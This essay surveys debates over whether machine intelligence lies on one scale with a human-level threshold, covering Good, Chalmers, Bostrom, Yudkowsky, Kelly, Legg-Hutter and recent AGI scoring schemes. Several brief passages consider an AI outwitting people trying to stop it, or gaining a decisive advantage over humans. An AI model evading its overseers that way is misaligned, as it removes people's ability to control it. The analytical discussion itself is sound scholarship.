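# Is machine intelligence a single scale with a human-level threshold? The critiques and the replies

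## The picture under dispute

The linear model of intelligence is the view that all minds, whether human, animal or artificial, can be ranked, at least roughly, from less intelligent to more intelligent. The threshold model is the view that something changes sharply when artificial intelligence (AI) passes a certain level, usually the human one. Many forecasts combine the two, predicting that machine intelligence will rise along a single scale to the human level, soon far exceed it, and abruptly change the world. Some critics, such as Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, hold that intelligence has too many dimensions for any single scale. Others accept the scale but doubt that the change will be abrupt.

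Both sides take most of their vocabulary from a few writers who worked before there were large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots.

### From narrow AI to superintelligence

Narrow AI is AI that performs one task or a small range of tasks. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, in passages from 2005 that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, described it as performing a specific function at human level or better. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, is the usual example. No chess program can find its way to city hall, and a self-driving car could not submit a legal chess move even if its camera could see the board. So a narrow system can beat every human at its task and still rank below all of them because it can do so little else. A system's place on the scale therefore depends on both how well it performs and how many things it can do.

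Kurzweil expected the gap in breadth to close gradually. He wrote that narrow AI "will continue to become less narrow" as engineers refined their methods and combined them into larger architectures. The resulting systems would cover wider domains and have several ways of approaching each problem, as people do.

That path leads to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. Definitions differ. In 2025, Google DeepMind described AGI as "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel also cite, sees no intrinsic tie between generality and human beings. He says researchers aim for *human-level* AGI because it gives them a concrete target to measure against. Superintelligence is a higher level, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*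 as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Consciousness is not required; Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) point to chess programs as machines that pursue a goal effectively without it.

The idea that the last stretch might go quickly is older than these terms. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. In a paragraph that later writers have often quoted, including Chalmers (2010) in *The Singularity*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.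 The first ultraintelligent machine would, he wrote, be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The term "intelligence explosion" now means accelerating progress caused by AI that improves AI.

One can apply Good's definition by comparing the machine with the cleverest human at each activity, without an overall score. Chalmers introduced such a score when he turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises. He wrote "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after, and AI++ soon after that. He acknowledges that the argument assumes intelligence exists and can be compared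 between systems, an assumption on which the definitions of AI+ and AI++ depend.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and people describe it by its speed and smoothness. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter on takeoff, he distinguished a slow takeoff of decades or centuries, a moderate one of months or years, and a fast one of minutes to days. He drew the passage as a rising curve crossed by horizontal lines. The lowest line, the human baseline, represents the effective intellectual ability of a representative adult with access to the information sources and technical aids of a developed country. He wrote that the best AI systems of 2014 were "far below the human baseline on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". After a machine reaches that line, it comes to the crossover, beyond which its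 own actions drive most of its further improvement. It then matches the combined intellectual capability of humanity, and finally reaches "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined capability of contemporary humanity.

The lines on Bostrom's chart stay at their 2014 height, which matters if people also become more capable. A more capable civilization would contribute more to AI research, so a machine would have to be more capable before its own contribution outweighed everyone else's. This would raise the crossover but not the line for strong superintelligence, so a machine could in principle reach strong superintelligence before the crossover.

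### How wide is the human range?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays on AI risk have shaped much of the later argument, argues in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) that human beings occupy only a small part of the scale. He places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein near the left end of a line, with the last two close together and a long stretch to the right of Einstein where there are no humans. Everyday life suggests a line that runs only from the village idiot to Einstein. Yudkowsky's argument is largely anatomical. He says that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, with perhaps some minor genetic differences between them, while the brains of chimpanzees and humans differ far more in design. He adds that a chimpanzee could not tell the two men apart.

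The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributes the disagreement to a cultural gap, since he had encountered the idea of a planet-sized computer at the age of twelve. This is a weak argument, and he partly concedes this by calling his own examples a case of generalizing from fiction.

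Neither man offers units. Yudkowsky's distance is between brain designs, and a small difference in design may make a large difference in results. Chalmers, who is generally sympathetic to the explosion argument, regards the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person, for example, as relatively small, yet it seems to be the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. People are therefore close together when measured by their brains but far apart when measured by what they have built.

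Depending on the spacing, steady progress can look like a sudden jump. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the chimpanzee is 20 units below the village idiot, Einstein is one unit above him, and AI gains one unit a year. A machine that starts at the chimpanzee's level will look stupid to everybody for twenty years, then go from village idiot to Einstein in one. If the two men were 20 units apart, as Hofstadter might have preferred, the same machine would take twenty years to get from one to the other. Yudkowsky made this point about apparent jumps himself, and Bostrom's book took it up, in a sentence that the Wikipedia article on Yudkowsky reproduces: an "apparently sharp jump in intelligence" may be due to nothing but anthropomorphism, because people take the village idiot and Einstein for the two ends of the scale.

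Yudkowsky also pictured minds as spread across a space of possible designs. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), he drew a sphere of possible minds with the whole human species inside one tiny dot, and he warned that two AI designs might have less in common with each other than a person has with a petunia. This picture is compatible with the line, since minds that differ in many ways could still be ranked on one measure, just as cities scattered across a map can be ranked by population. But it is much less clear what to measure when ranking minds than when ranking cities.

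### Four claims in one picture

Writers for and against the picture often run together four claims that it contains:

1. All minds have a place on one scale from less to more intelligent (the linear model).
2. Human level is a point on that scale.
3. Something changes sharply when AI passes that point (the threshold model).
4. Progress is fast.

Sections 2 to 5 deal with the first claim, section 9 with the second, sections 6 and 7 with the third, and section 8 with the fourth.

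As worded, the second claim depends on the first, since a point on a scale requires a scale, and the third depends on the second. This dependence comes mostly from the wording. If one restates the threshold as a level of a particular ability, such as the ability to do AI research, none of the claims settles the others.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that linearity concerns the order of minds, not how quickly they advance. Minds could fall on a single scale even if AI took centuries to move up it. But the familiar exponential curve does depend on linearity. It plots intelligence against time, and if minds have no such order, there is nothing to plot on the vertical axis. Something else, such as computing power or spending, may be growing exponentially, but intelligence can't be.

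The shape of the curve depends on more than the order of the scores. If an AI system scores 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in successive years, its growth is exponential. If each score is replaced by its base-2 logarithm, the scores become 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The ranking is unchanged, but the growth is now linear. Chalmers raises this objection to his own argument for an intelligence explosion. He says that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure on which it fails. His remedy is to admit only measures that agree well enough with intuition. This seems rather weak, since Yudkowsky and Hofstadter, both well informed, have such different intuitions about where to put Einstein on the scale.

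Progress can be fast without a threshold at the human level. If an AI's score doubles every six months, it takes one year to go from a quarter of the human score to parity and another year to reach four times the human score, with no change in the growth rate at parity. A discontinuity is a jump well above what the earlier trend predicted, so a smooth exponential contains none, however steep.

Someone can believe in the threshold and still expect it to take a long time to reach. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He also cites bolder predictions. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Yudkowsky in 1996 expected the explosion by 2021, and Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. The first two dates have passed, which counts against what Good and the younger Yudkowsky believed about pace but doesn't affect the first three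 claims.

Someone might accept the scale and the human point on it and still deny that anything changes abruptly there. The simplest reason is diminishing returns, which Chalmers considers perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. Suppose each generation of AI designs the next, and the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. The total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations there are. With a constant 10% gain per generation, capability grows a hundredfold after 49 generations. Chalmers leans towards the second pattern or something steeper, because he thinks a 10% gain in the relevant abilities would probably bring breakthroughs worth more than 10%. This is a judgement about how research works, and the existence of a scale does not support it.

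A sharp change does not have to come at human level, either. In an early mailing-list post, *Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky estimated that a self-improving AI would meet a bottleneck and then make "a sharp snap upwards", starting below human level. Chalmers notes that a system well below human intelligence could set off the process if it could improve itself, although he finds it unclear whether such a system is possible.

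People most often overlook the last combination, which is to reject the single scale but still expect an abrupt change. One argument for this view relies on speed alone. Chalmers quotes a calculation from Yudkowsky's 1996 essay in which computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work. Once human-level AIs do the designing, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the designers now think twice as fast, and later doublings take six months, three months and so on. The series sums to four years, and physical limits must stop the doublings before then. The AIs do not become more intelligent in Chalmers's sense, since he does not count pure gains in speed as gains in intelligence.

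The other route relies on a single ability. In a section titled "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence", Chalmers rebuilds the argument from two capacities, *G* and *H*. *G* has to be self-amplifying, meaning that whoever has more of it is at least proportionately better at creating systems that have it. His candidate is programming ability. If people can build a system with δ times their own *G*, where δ is greater than 1, that system can build one with at least δ² times the human level, the next can reach δ³, and *G* explodes unless something like a disaster or a deliberate halt intervenes. *H* is a capacity that people care about for its own sake, such as some kind of scientific reasoning, and it has to rise at least a little whenever *G* rises enough. The argument doesn't require anyone to judge which of two minds is more intelligent overall. A commenter on *Superintelligence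 6* made a similar point more simply, suggesting that an AI that was superb at warfare or financial trading, and able to outwit the people trying to stop it, might take off without what anyone would call general intelligence.

Giving up the scale makes the explosion argument harder to make, though. Anyone arguing in terms of *G* and *H* has to show that other abilities rise with the one that explodes, which can seem obvious when intelligence is treated as a single quantity. Chalmers finds this easier to believe of the capacity to do science than of the capacity to be happy. He suspects that enough abilities would follow to make the explosion interesting, but he treats the extent of the correlation as an open question.

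## Why many abilities do not give one ranking

A chess match ranks two players at chess. To rank them by intelligence, someone has to combine their results on many tasks, and there is more than one way to combine them.

The least controversial way to compare systems is by dominance. One system dominates another if it is at least as good at every task and better at one or more. Suppose three systems take three tests, each scored out of 100.

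| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 20 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 15 |

A and B both beat C on all three tasks, so both dominate it. Neither dominates the other, because A is well ahead on the first two tasks and B on the third. Mathematicians call an ordering that ranks some pairs but not others a partial order. Leaving A and B unranked is different from calling them equal. If they were equal, any improvement in A would put it ahead, but A could go from 90 to 95 on the first task and still not dominate B.

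Dominance becomes rarer as the number of tasks grows. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two systems does better at each task. The chance that one system does better at every task is one in four with three tasks and about one in 500 with ten. Real abilities are not independent in this way, and the more they rise together, the more often one system will dominate another. Section 4 covers how much they do.

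Ranking A against B requires deciding how much each task counts. With equal weights, A leads by 66.7 to 63.3. With half the weight on the third task and a quarter on each of the others, B leads by 65 to 55. B overtakes A once the third task carries more than 37.5% of the weight, and nothing in the scores justifies choosing a weight above or below that figure. C comes last whatever the weights.

Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on how the tester divides up the tasks. If the third task is vision, for example, one tester might count it once and another might split it into recognizing objects, judging distances and reading charts. If A scores 20 and B scores 70 on each of these three parts, B leads by 66 to 48 on the equally weighted average of what are now five tasks.

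### No privileged tasks or weights

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any way of making these choices for intelligence is arbitrary. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are a great many kinds of goals and environments, and no definitive list of them. They imagine a researcher who sorts cognitive work into types, weights them, tests a system on each, and combines the results with a formula that heavily penalizes gross incompetence at anything important. The system might score 3.56 on her Model X. But, they write, "there will always be a Model Y that yields a very different result" and is about as plausible.

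They object that human-level intelligence is a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard. It shifts because people revise it when machines reach it. Mastery of chess was considered a pinnacle of human intellect until computers achieved it, and the AI pioneer John McCarthy reputedly joked that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". Tests of AI are revised in a similar way. VentureBeat reported that the company Artificial Analysis replaced popular tests when it overhauled its index of AI models. The same report describes CritPT, a set of 71 physics research problems on which the best model then scored 11.5%.

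The human-level standard is vague because nobody has a rule for weighing strengths against weaknesses. A language model can absorb far more text than any person, but it is unclear how many failures at everyday tasks that should offset. Critics also call the standard unprincipled because it singles out one species. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they are poor at human skills such as spelling, so it is unclear why humans should be the standard instead. Humans also have a peculiar mix of abilities. They learn languages easily but find abstract logic hard, read slowly, and can hold very little in working memory.

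The complaint about shifting seems the easiest to answer, since researchers can write down a definition and keep to it. The complaint about principle is weak against someone who picks human level for a practical reason, such as wanting to know when machines could do people's jobs. Vagueness is a more serious problem for the linear model because it affects the order itself.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that the scale measures any real, unified thing. They follow the psychologist Howard Gardner, who held that people are predisposed to a variety of specific intellectual operations rather than having one all-purpose mechanism. Their main example is vision. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it is hard to see why that ability belongs in the same construct as solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out, however, would exclude a large part of most people's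 cognition.

Many psychologists would dispute this for human beings. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and the standard theory of human abilities has a general factor at the top. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that such correlations hold at best within one species. Language models can already score above the human average on IQ tests, and nobody concludes that they have everything that usually accompanies such a score in a person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also say that a single scale loses a lot of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak", so part of their case depends on measurements of AI systems rather than on philosophical argument.

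Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not construct a Model Y, and by a "very different result" they could mean a different score or a different order. Model Y could easily change both the scores and the order of A and B. For A and C, a Model Y that uses these three tasks may change the scores a great deal, but it can't rank C above A unless it penalizes success.

### Strange intelligence

If abilities can come in any combination, we have no reason to expect an AI system to have the human combination. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence familiar to the degree that it resembles ours, either in what it does or in how it does it. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's. AI is stranger still, they say, since even an octopus has to find food and a mate. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and sometimes both within one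 domain. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes today's chatbots as "savant systems" that far exceed people in some ways but struggle with things like counting.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the idea to a long dispute about image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Researchers can make a change to a picture that people don't notice but that causes the program to get the label badly wrong. In 2015 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that such programs had not learned the underlying concepts and had built a "Potemkin village" that looks sound only on ordinary pictures. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to features that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel take this to show that the programs have blind spots, as people do. Optical illusions fool almost everyone, but nobody counts them as evidence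 that humans lack general intelligence.

If intelligence were a single scale, one absurd mistake would be enough to place a system on it. A program that mistook a strawberry for a toy poodle would have to be far below us. If intelligence is many abilities, the mistake shows only that the program is bad at that kind of picture, and a brilliant result is equally limited as evidence. When one system scores far above another on one test and far below it on a second, which system seems more intelligent depends on which result you see.

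This should not excuse every failure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that such errors do not show a lack of general intelligence *on their own*, so many failures across many kinds of task could still be evidence of one. A single failure can also refute a strong enough claim. If a company says that its system is at least as good as people at everything, one ordinary task at which the system reliably does worse shows that the claim is false.

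### A measure that counts every environment

One way to avoid choosing tasks is to include all of them. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which is close to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition. Unlike them, they turn it into a single number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum running over every environment μ in the set E.

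- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses its next action from the history of what it has done, observed and received.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples the environment tosses two coins, and the agent earns a dollar if it has guessed the number of heads.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
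- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, a quantity called its Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.
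- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A certain fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but 58 would be scored as wrong on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards agents, on average, for choosing the simple pattern.

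*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor, and the appeal does seem to have a gap. Preferring simple hypotheses may be a good rule for an agent guessing what sort of environment it is in, but that alone does not show that success in simple environments is a larger part of intelligence than success in complex ones.

Deep Blue gets a very low score on this measure, because it earns almost no reward outside chess, and chess is complex enough to have little weight. It ranks below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward and usually repeats the best one. Legg and Hutter accept this result, since they set out to measure generality. They also admit that K is not computable, so nobody can work out an exact score for any agent. Even so, every agent has a score in principle, which makes any two agents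 comparable.

The phrase "shortest program" causes difficulty because a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. A game that takes ten lines in one programming language may take a thousand in another. Legg and Hutter therefore have to fix a reference machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. They argue that the choice hardly affects K, because any such machine can run a translator for any other. Switching machines then adds at most a fixed number of bits, which they say is small for reasonable machines.

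A small change in K can still change the weight a lot. Adding 20 bits to a program of a million bits barely changes its length, but it divides the weight by about a million. Suppose that one game needs 10 bits on a certain machine and another needs 20. One agent gets full reward in the 10-bit game and nothing in the other, and a second agent does the reverse. On these two games alone, the first agent's score is 1,024 times as high as the second's. On a machine where the program lengths are swapped, the second agent's score is 1,024 times as high as the first's.

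Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of weights can move scores across almost the whole range. (Marcus Hutter co-wrote both papers.) Their main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Hutter, which gets the highest possible score if it uses the same reference machine as the measure. They describe an environment in which AIXI's first action brings zero reward for ever, while any other first action brings full reward for ever. They then give this one environment, for example, 99.9% of the total weight. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with any other action scores at least 0.999. They also show that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some choice of weights brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. These weights mostly go to an environment that punishes any departure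 from that agent's behaviour. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

A defender can reply that these machines are unnatural, and Leike and Hutter agree. A natural reference machine would give the scale a principled basis again. They report one serious attempt to find one. In 2010 Markus Müller looked for a stable average over machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but no such average exists. Another idea is to allow only machines with a short translator to and from some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard machine. As of 2015, Leike and Hutter knew of no natural candidate. This is Chilson and Schwitzgebel's Model Y in mathematical form, but the theorem leaves open whether the machines anyone would seriously propose give different rankings in cases people care about. Deep Blue might score below the program with the table on all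 of them.

Another theorem in the same paper poses a bigger problem for dominance, because it shows that no agent dominates any other over the set of all computable environments. If two agents ever behave differently, some environment leads them to the point where their actions differ, then rewards one of them forever and the other never. In the worked example, someone can therefore always invent a fourth task at which C wins, so that C is no longer dominated. Dominance needs no weights, but it can rank agents only after someone has decided which tasks to leave out.

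### A score based on human abilities

One way to limit the tasks is to draw them from human psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues base their list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of statistical work on mental tests. One version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. They leave out six physical or sensory ones, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains, and derive ten abilities for machines from the rest. Each counts for 10% of the score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

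The ten abilities divide into smaller tasks, which anyone can grade by hand. To test long-term memory storage, for example, a grader checks whether the system can recall the name of somebody it met yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
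| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

These totals are from October 2025, and companies have released stronger models since, so 57% does not show where AI stood a year later. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still uses the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, who wrote at the time that 100% was unlikely within a year because of unsolved problems such as continual learning.

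The score answers the complaint that the standard keeps shifting. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of rival definitions of AGI, points out that psychological theory fixed the ten-part structure in advance, so nobody can drop an ability after seeing that a system lacks it. But it separates the theory from later AI-specific choices, including the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues chose 10% each to favour breadth, and they concede that this is one of many possible configurations. Leaving out the six other abilities was also a choice. Restoring them with equal weight would lower GPT-5's total from 57% to about 36% if it scored zero on all six.

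None of this affects the order of the two models. GPT-5 does better than GPT-4 on seven of the ten abilities and equally well on the other three, so it dominates. It also does at least as well on each of the 47 narrower abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues mark separately. GPT-5 therefore ranks higher under any weights that count at least one ability on which the two differ. The weights do change the overall scores. If memory storage carried half the weight and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 32% and GPT-4 15%.

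Besides choosing weights, one must choose how to combine the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, but adding scores lets excellent mathematics make up for having no memory. They acknowledge this problem, warning that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculates the scores with stricter averages. He raises each ability's score to a power *p*, takes the mean, and then takes the *p*-th root. With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more, and at zero the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together instead of adding them. With equal weights on the three tasks, the geometric mean would reverse the order of A and B, putting B ahead by 63.2 to 54.5.

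For GPT-5, the ordinary average is 58% (Fourati used a slightly earlier figure), the geometric mean is 16%, and the result at *p* = −1 is zero. Fourati's preferred measure averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, and gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. GPT-4 does not score higher than GPT-5 at any value of *p*, since raising a score can't lower any of these averages.

The stricter numbers are fragile. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its true geometric mean is zero. Fourati gets 16% only because he replaces zeros with one in a million, and using one in a billion would give about 8%. Raising memory storage alone from zero to 30% of the human standard would add three points to the ordinary average but lift the geometric mean from 16% to roughly 55%. Fourati supports his measure by noting that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning,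 where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests have no common unit. He grants that "no single scalar", including his own, can fully capture general intelligence.

The AGI score also has a ceiling. A system gets 10% for mathematics whether it just meets the standard or far exceeds every human mathematician. The score therefore measures how much of a human profile a system covers and can't rank minds above the human level. The ceiling isn't a flaw in a definition of human-level AI, but the linear model needs a scale that continues past the human level.

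### Rankings that survive

A defender of the scale doesn't have to find the one correct set of weights, because a ranking that holds under all reasonable weights is still informative. More pairs of systems can be ranked this way than by dominance alone. Suppose everyone agrees that the third task in the worked example deserves between 10% and 30% of the weight. They would then all rank A above B, even though A does not dominate B and they still disagree about the exact weights.

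Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept at least one ranking of this kind. They say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness", so Model X and Model Y would give the same ranking. Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4 is another case. Test results can also determine the weights, as they do when Epoch AI estimates a single ability for each model, with a margin of error.

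Even when every choice of weights gives the same order, the size of the gaps can still depend on the weights. GPT-5 leads GPT-4 by 30 points with equal weights, but by about 17 if memory storage counts for half. The growth curves discussed in section 1 depend on those gaps. And for intelligence in general, unlike in a made-up example, nobody has defined reasonable weights in a way that rules out those that would change the order.

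A specific purpose can determine a ranking where a general idea of intelligence can't. For a firm whose work is 10% the third task and 45% each of the other two, A's weighted average score is 83 and B's is 61. If the third task makes up 80% of a firm's work and the other two 10% each, A's is 34 and B's is 68. Both firms can rank the systems correctly without agreeing on which is more intelligent. The purpose can also determine how to combine the scores. Suppose that a job requires all three tasks in succession, that one failure ruins it, and that each score is an independent chance of success. Multiplying the scores, as the geometric mean does, is then the right way to predict how often each system completes the job, which is about 16% of the time for A and 25% for B.

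Chilson and Schwitzgebel could accept all of this, since they regard general intelligence as relative to the goals and environments of interest. They disagree with people who apply a ranking made for one purpose to another. Someone who asks whether AI will speed up AI research can rank systems by the tasks that research involves, and that ranking may be sound. But it is no reason to expect the same order in diplomacy or nursing without separate evidence that those abilities are correlated.

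## Whether superintelligence needs a single ranking

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an April 2017 essay, that because minds have no single order, "more intelligent than any human" means nothing. He listed five assumptions behind the forecast that superhuman AI will soon take over, and answered them with five claims.

| Assumptions Kelly attributes to the forecasters | Kelly's counter-claims |
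|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless |
| People will make AI into a general-purpose intelligence like their own | People do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs won't either |
| People can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit the emulation of human thinking in other media |
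| Intelligence can expand without limit | The dimensions of intelligence are not infinite |
| Superintelligence can solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

Kelly's case for the first counter-claim is mostly biological. People used to picture evolution as a ladder with humans at the top, but every living species has about three billion years of successful reproduction behind it, so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person. Kelly thinks the ladder of intelligence is just as mythical. Nobody can correctly rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and zoologists have many measures for many kinds of cognition. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do.

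Kelly doubts that minds can be general-purpose, citing an engineer's maxim that no design can be the best at everything. On silicon, he says that all computers are equivalent only if they have unlimited time and memory, so in practice a mind that runs on very different hardware will think differently. He also asks why people assume that the limit of intelligence is far above them, when they might already be close to it. He calls the last assumption in the table "thinkism", and objects that cells take time to grow however clever the biologist is, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider.

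Most of this concerns what AI will be like or how much it will achieve. Only the first counter-claim would make the idea of superhuman AI meaningless, and Kelly does not keep to it. He predicts that AIs will exceed people in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". That prediction can be true or false only if the idea of an entity that does everything better makes sense, and most people would call such an entity superhuman. Anyone who argues that superhuman AI is impossible also has to assume that the idea is meaningful. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), for example, argues that nobody can build AGI because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems involved.

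### Better at everything, without a score

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, observes that superintelligence could exist even if all five of his counter-claims were true. It would have to outperform people, but it would not have to resemble human intelligence or be unlimited.

The writer's example is the center fielder in baseball, who has to run, throw, judge pitches, and hit both accurately and hard. These are separate skills, but every major league center fielder is far better than the writer at each of them, and therefore better at playing center field. This is dominance, which can be established without weighting the skills. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence has nearly the same form, since it compares a machine with people domain by domain, without requiring a total score.

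Suppose that the best human experts score 60 in each of mathematics, persuasion and engineering. One machine scores 95, 70 and 80, and another scores 70, 95 and 80. Both machines beat the experts in all three fields. Which machine is more intelligent depends on how much weight mathematics gets relative to persuasion, and the question may have no answer. So systems can be superintelligent even if nobody can rank them against each other.

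The definition does need a list of domains, though. A commenter on the Princeton post pointed out that people know fairly well which skills a center fielder needs, and asked whether they know as well which skills make up intelligence. That is a fair objection. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments, so Bostrom has to restrict the comparison to domains "of interest". "Virtually all" also brings back some of the trouble with counting tasks. A machine that beats people in 97 domains out of 100 seems to qualify, but if someone splits each of the other three domains into ten, the machine is ahead in only 97 out of 127, or 76%. The concept is vague at the edge but has clear cases, such as a machine that is ahead on everything anyone thinks to list.

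A machine may not need to be ahead in every domain to have a decisive advantage. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers no to the question in its title. Yudkowsky and Soares also grant that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power, and that progress can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. But animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, and there is still a clear gap between humans and chimpanzees. They argue that a similar gap could open between AI and humans. Kelly's squirrel illustrates their point well. Squirrels are better than people at remembering acorns, but this has no effect on who decides whether to cut down the forest. The comparison can't show that anyone will build an AI so far ahead of people.

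Google DeepMind has since proposed a more demanding standard. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence (ASI) must outperform large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The report gives the example of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would have to beat them reliably, and perhaps in a tenth of the time. The report limits them to 2010 technology because they could otherwise build a superintelligence and ask it to do the task.

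Genewein and colleagues also describe intelligence as a continuum, with the Legg-Hutter measure as its theoretical basis. That measure has the problem of the reference machine. They say they do not use it literally, and suggest it could be restricted to tasks of "current and future human interest". Their definition of superintelligence does not seem to need the measure, because one could compare a machine with a whole research field, problem by problem, without knowing anyone's score on a universal scale. The continuum matters more for their belief that there is much room above the human level, and they accept that actual systems may have jagged profiles along the way.

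Kelly argues that "no one entity" will outdo people at everything. He compares minds with industrial machines, which as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, though no one machine beats an average person at everything. But some accounts of superintelligence allow a single system to consist of millions of instances working in parallel. If a well-coordinated collection of programs counts as one system, Kelly could be right about each program and superintelligence could still exist.

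So it is an empirical question whether anyone will build such a system, and how. According to the Princeton post, if machine intelligence stays multi-dimensional, there will be no single moment when machines overtake people. Machines would pass people gradually, in one dimension after another, as they had already been doing for years.

### What Bostrom's equations assume

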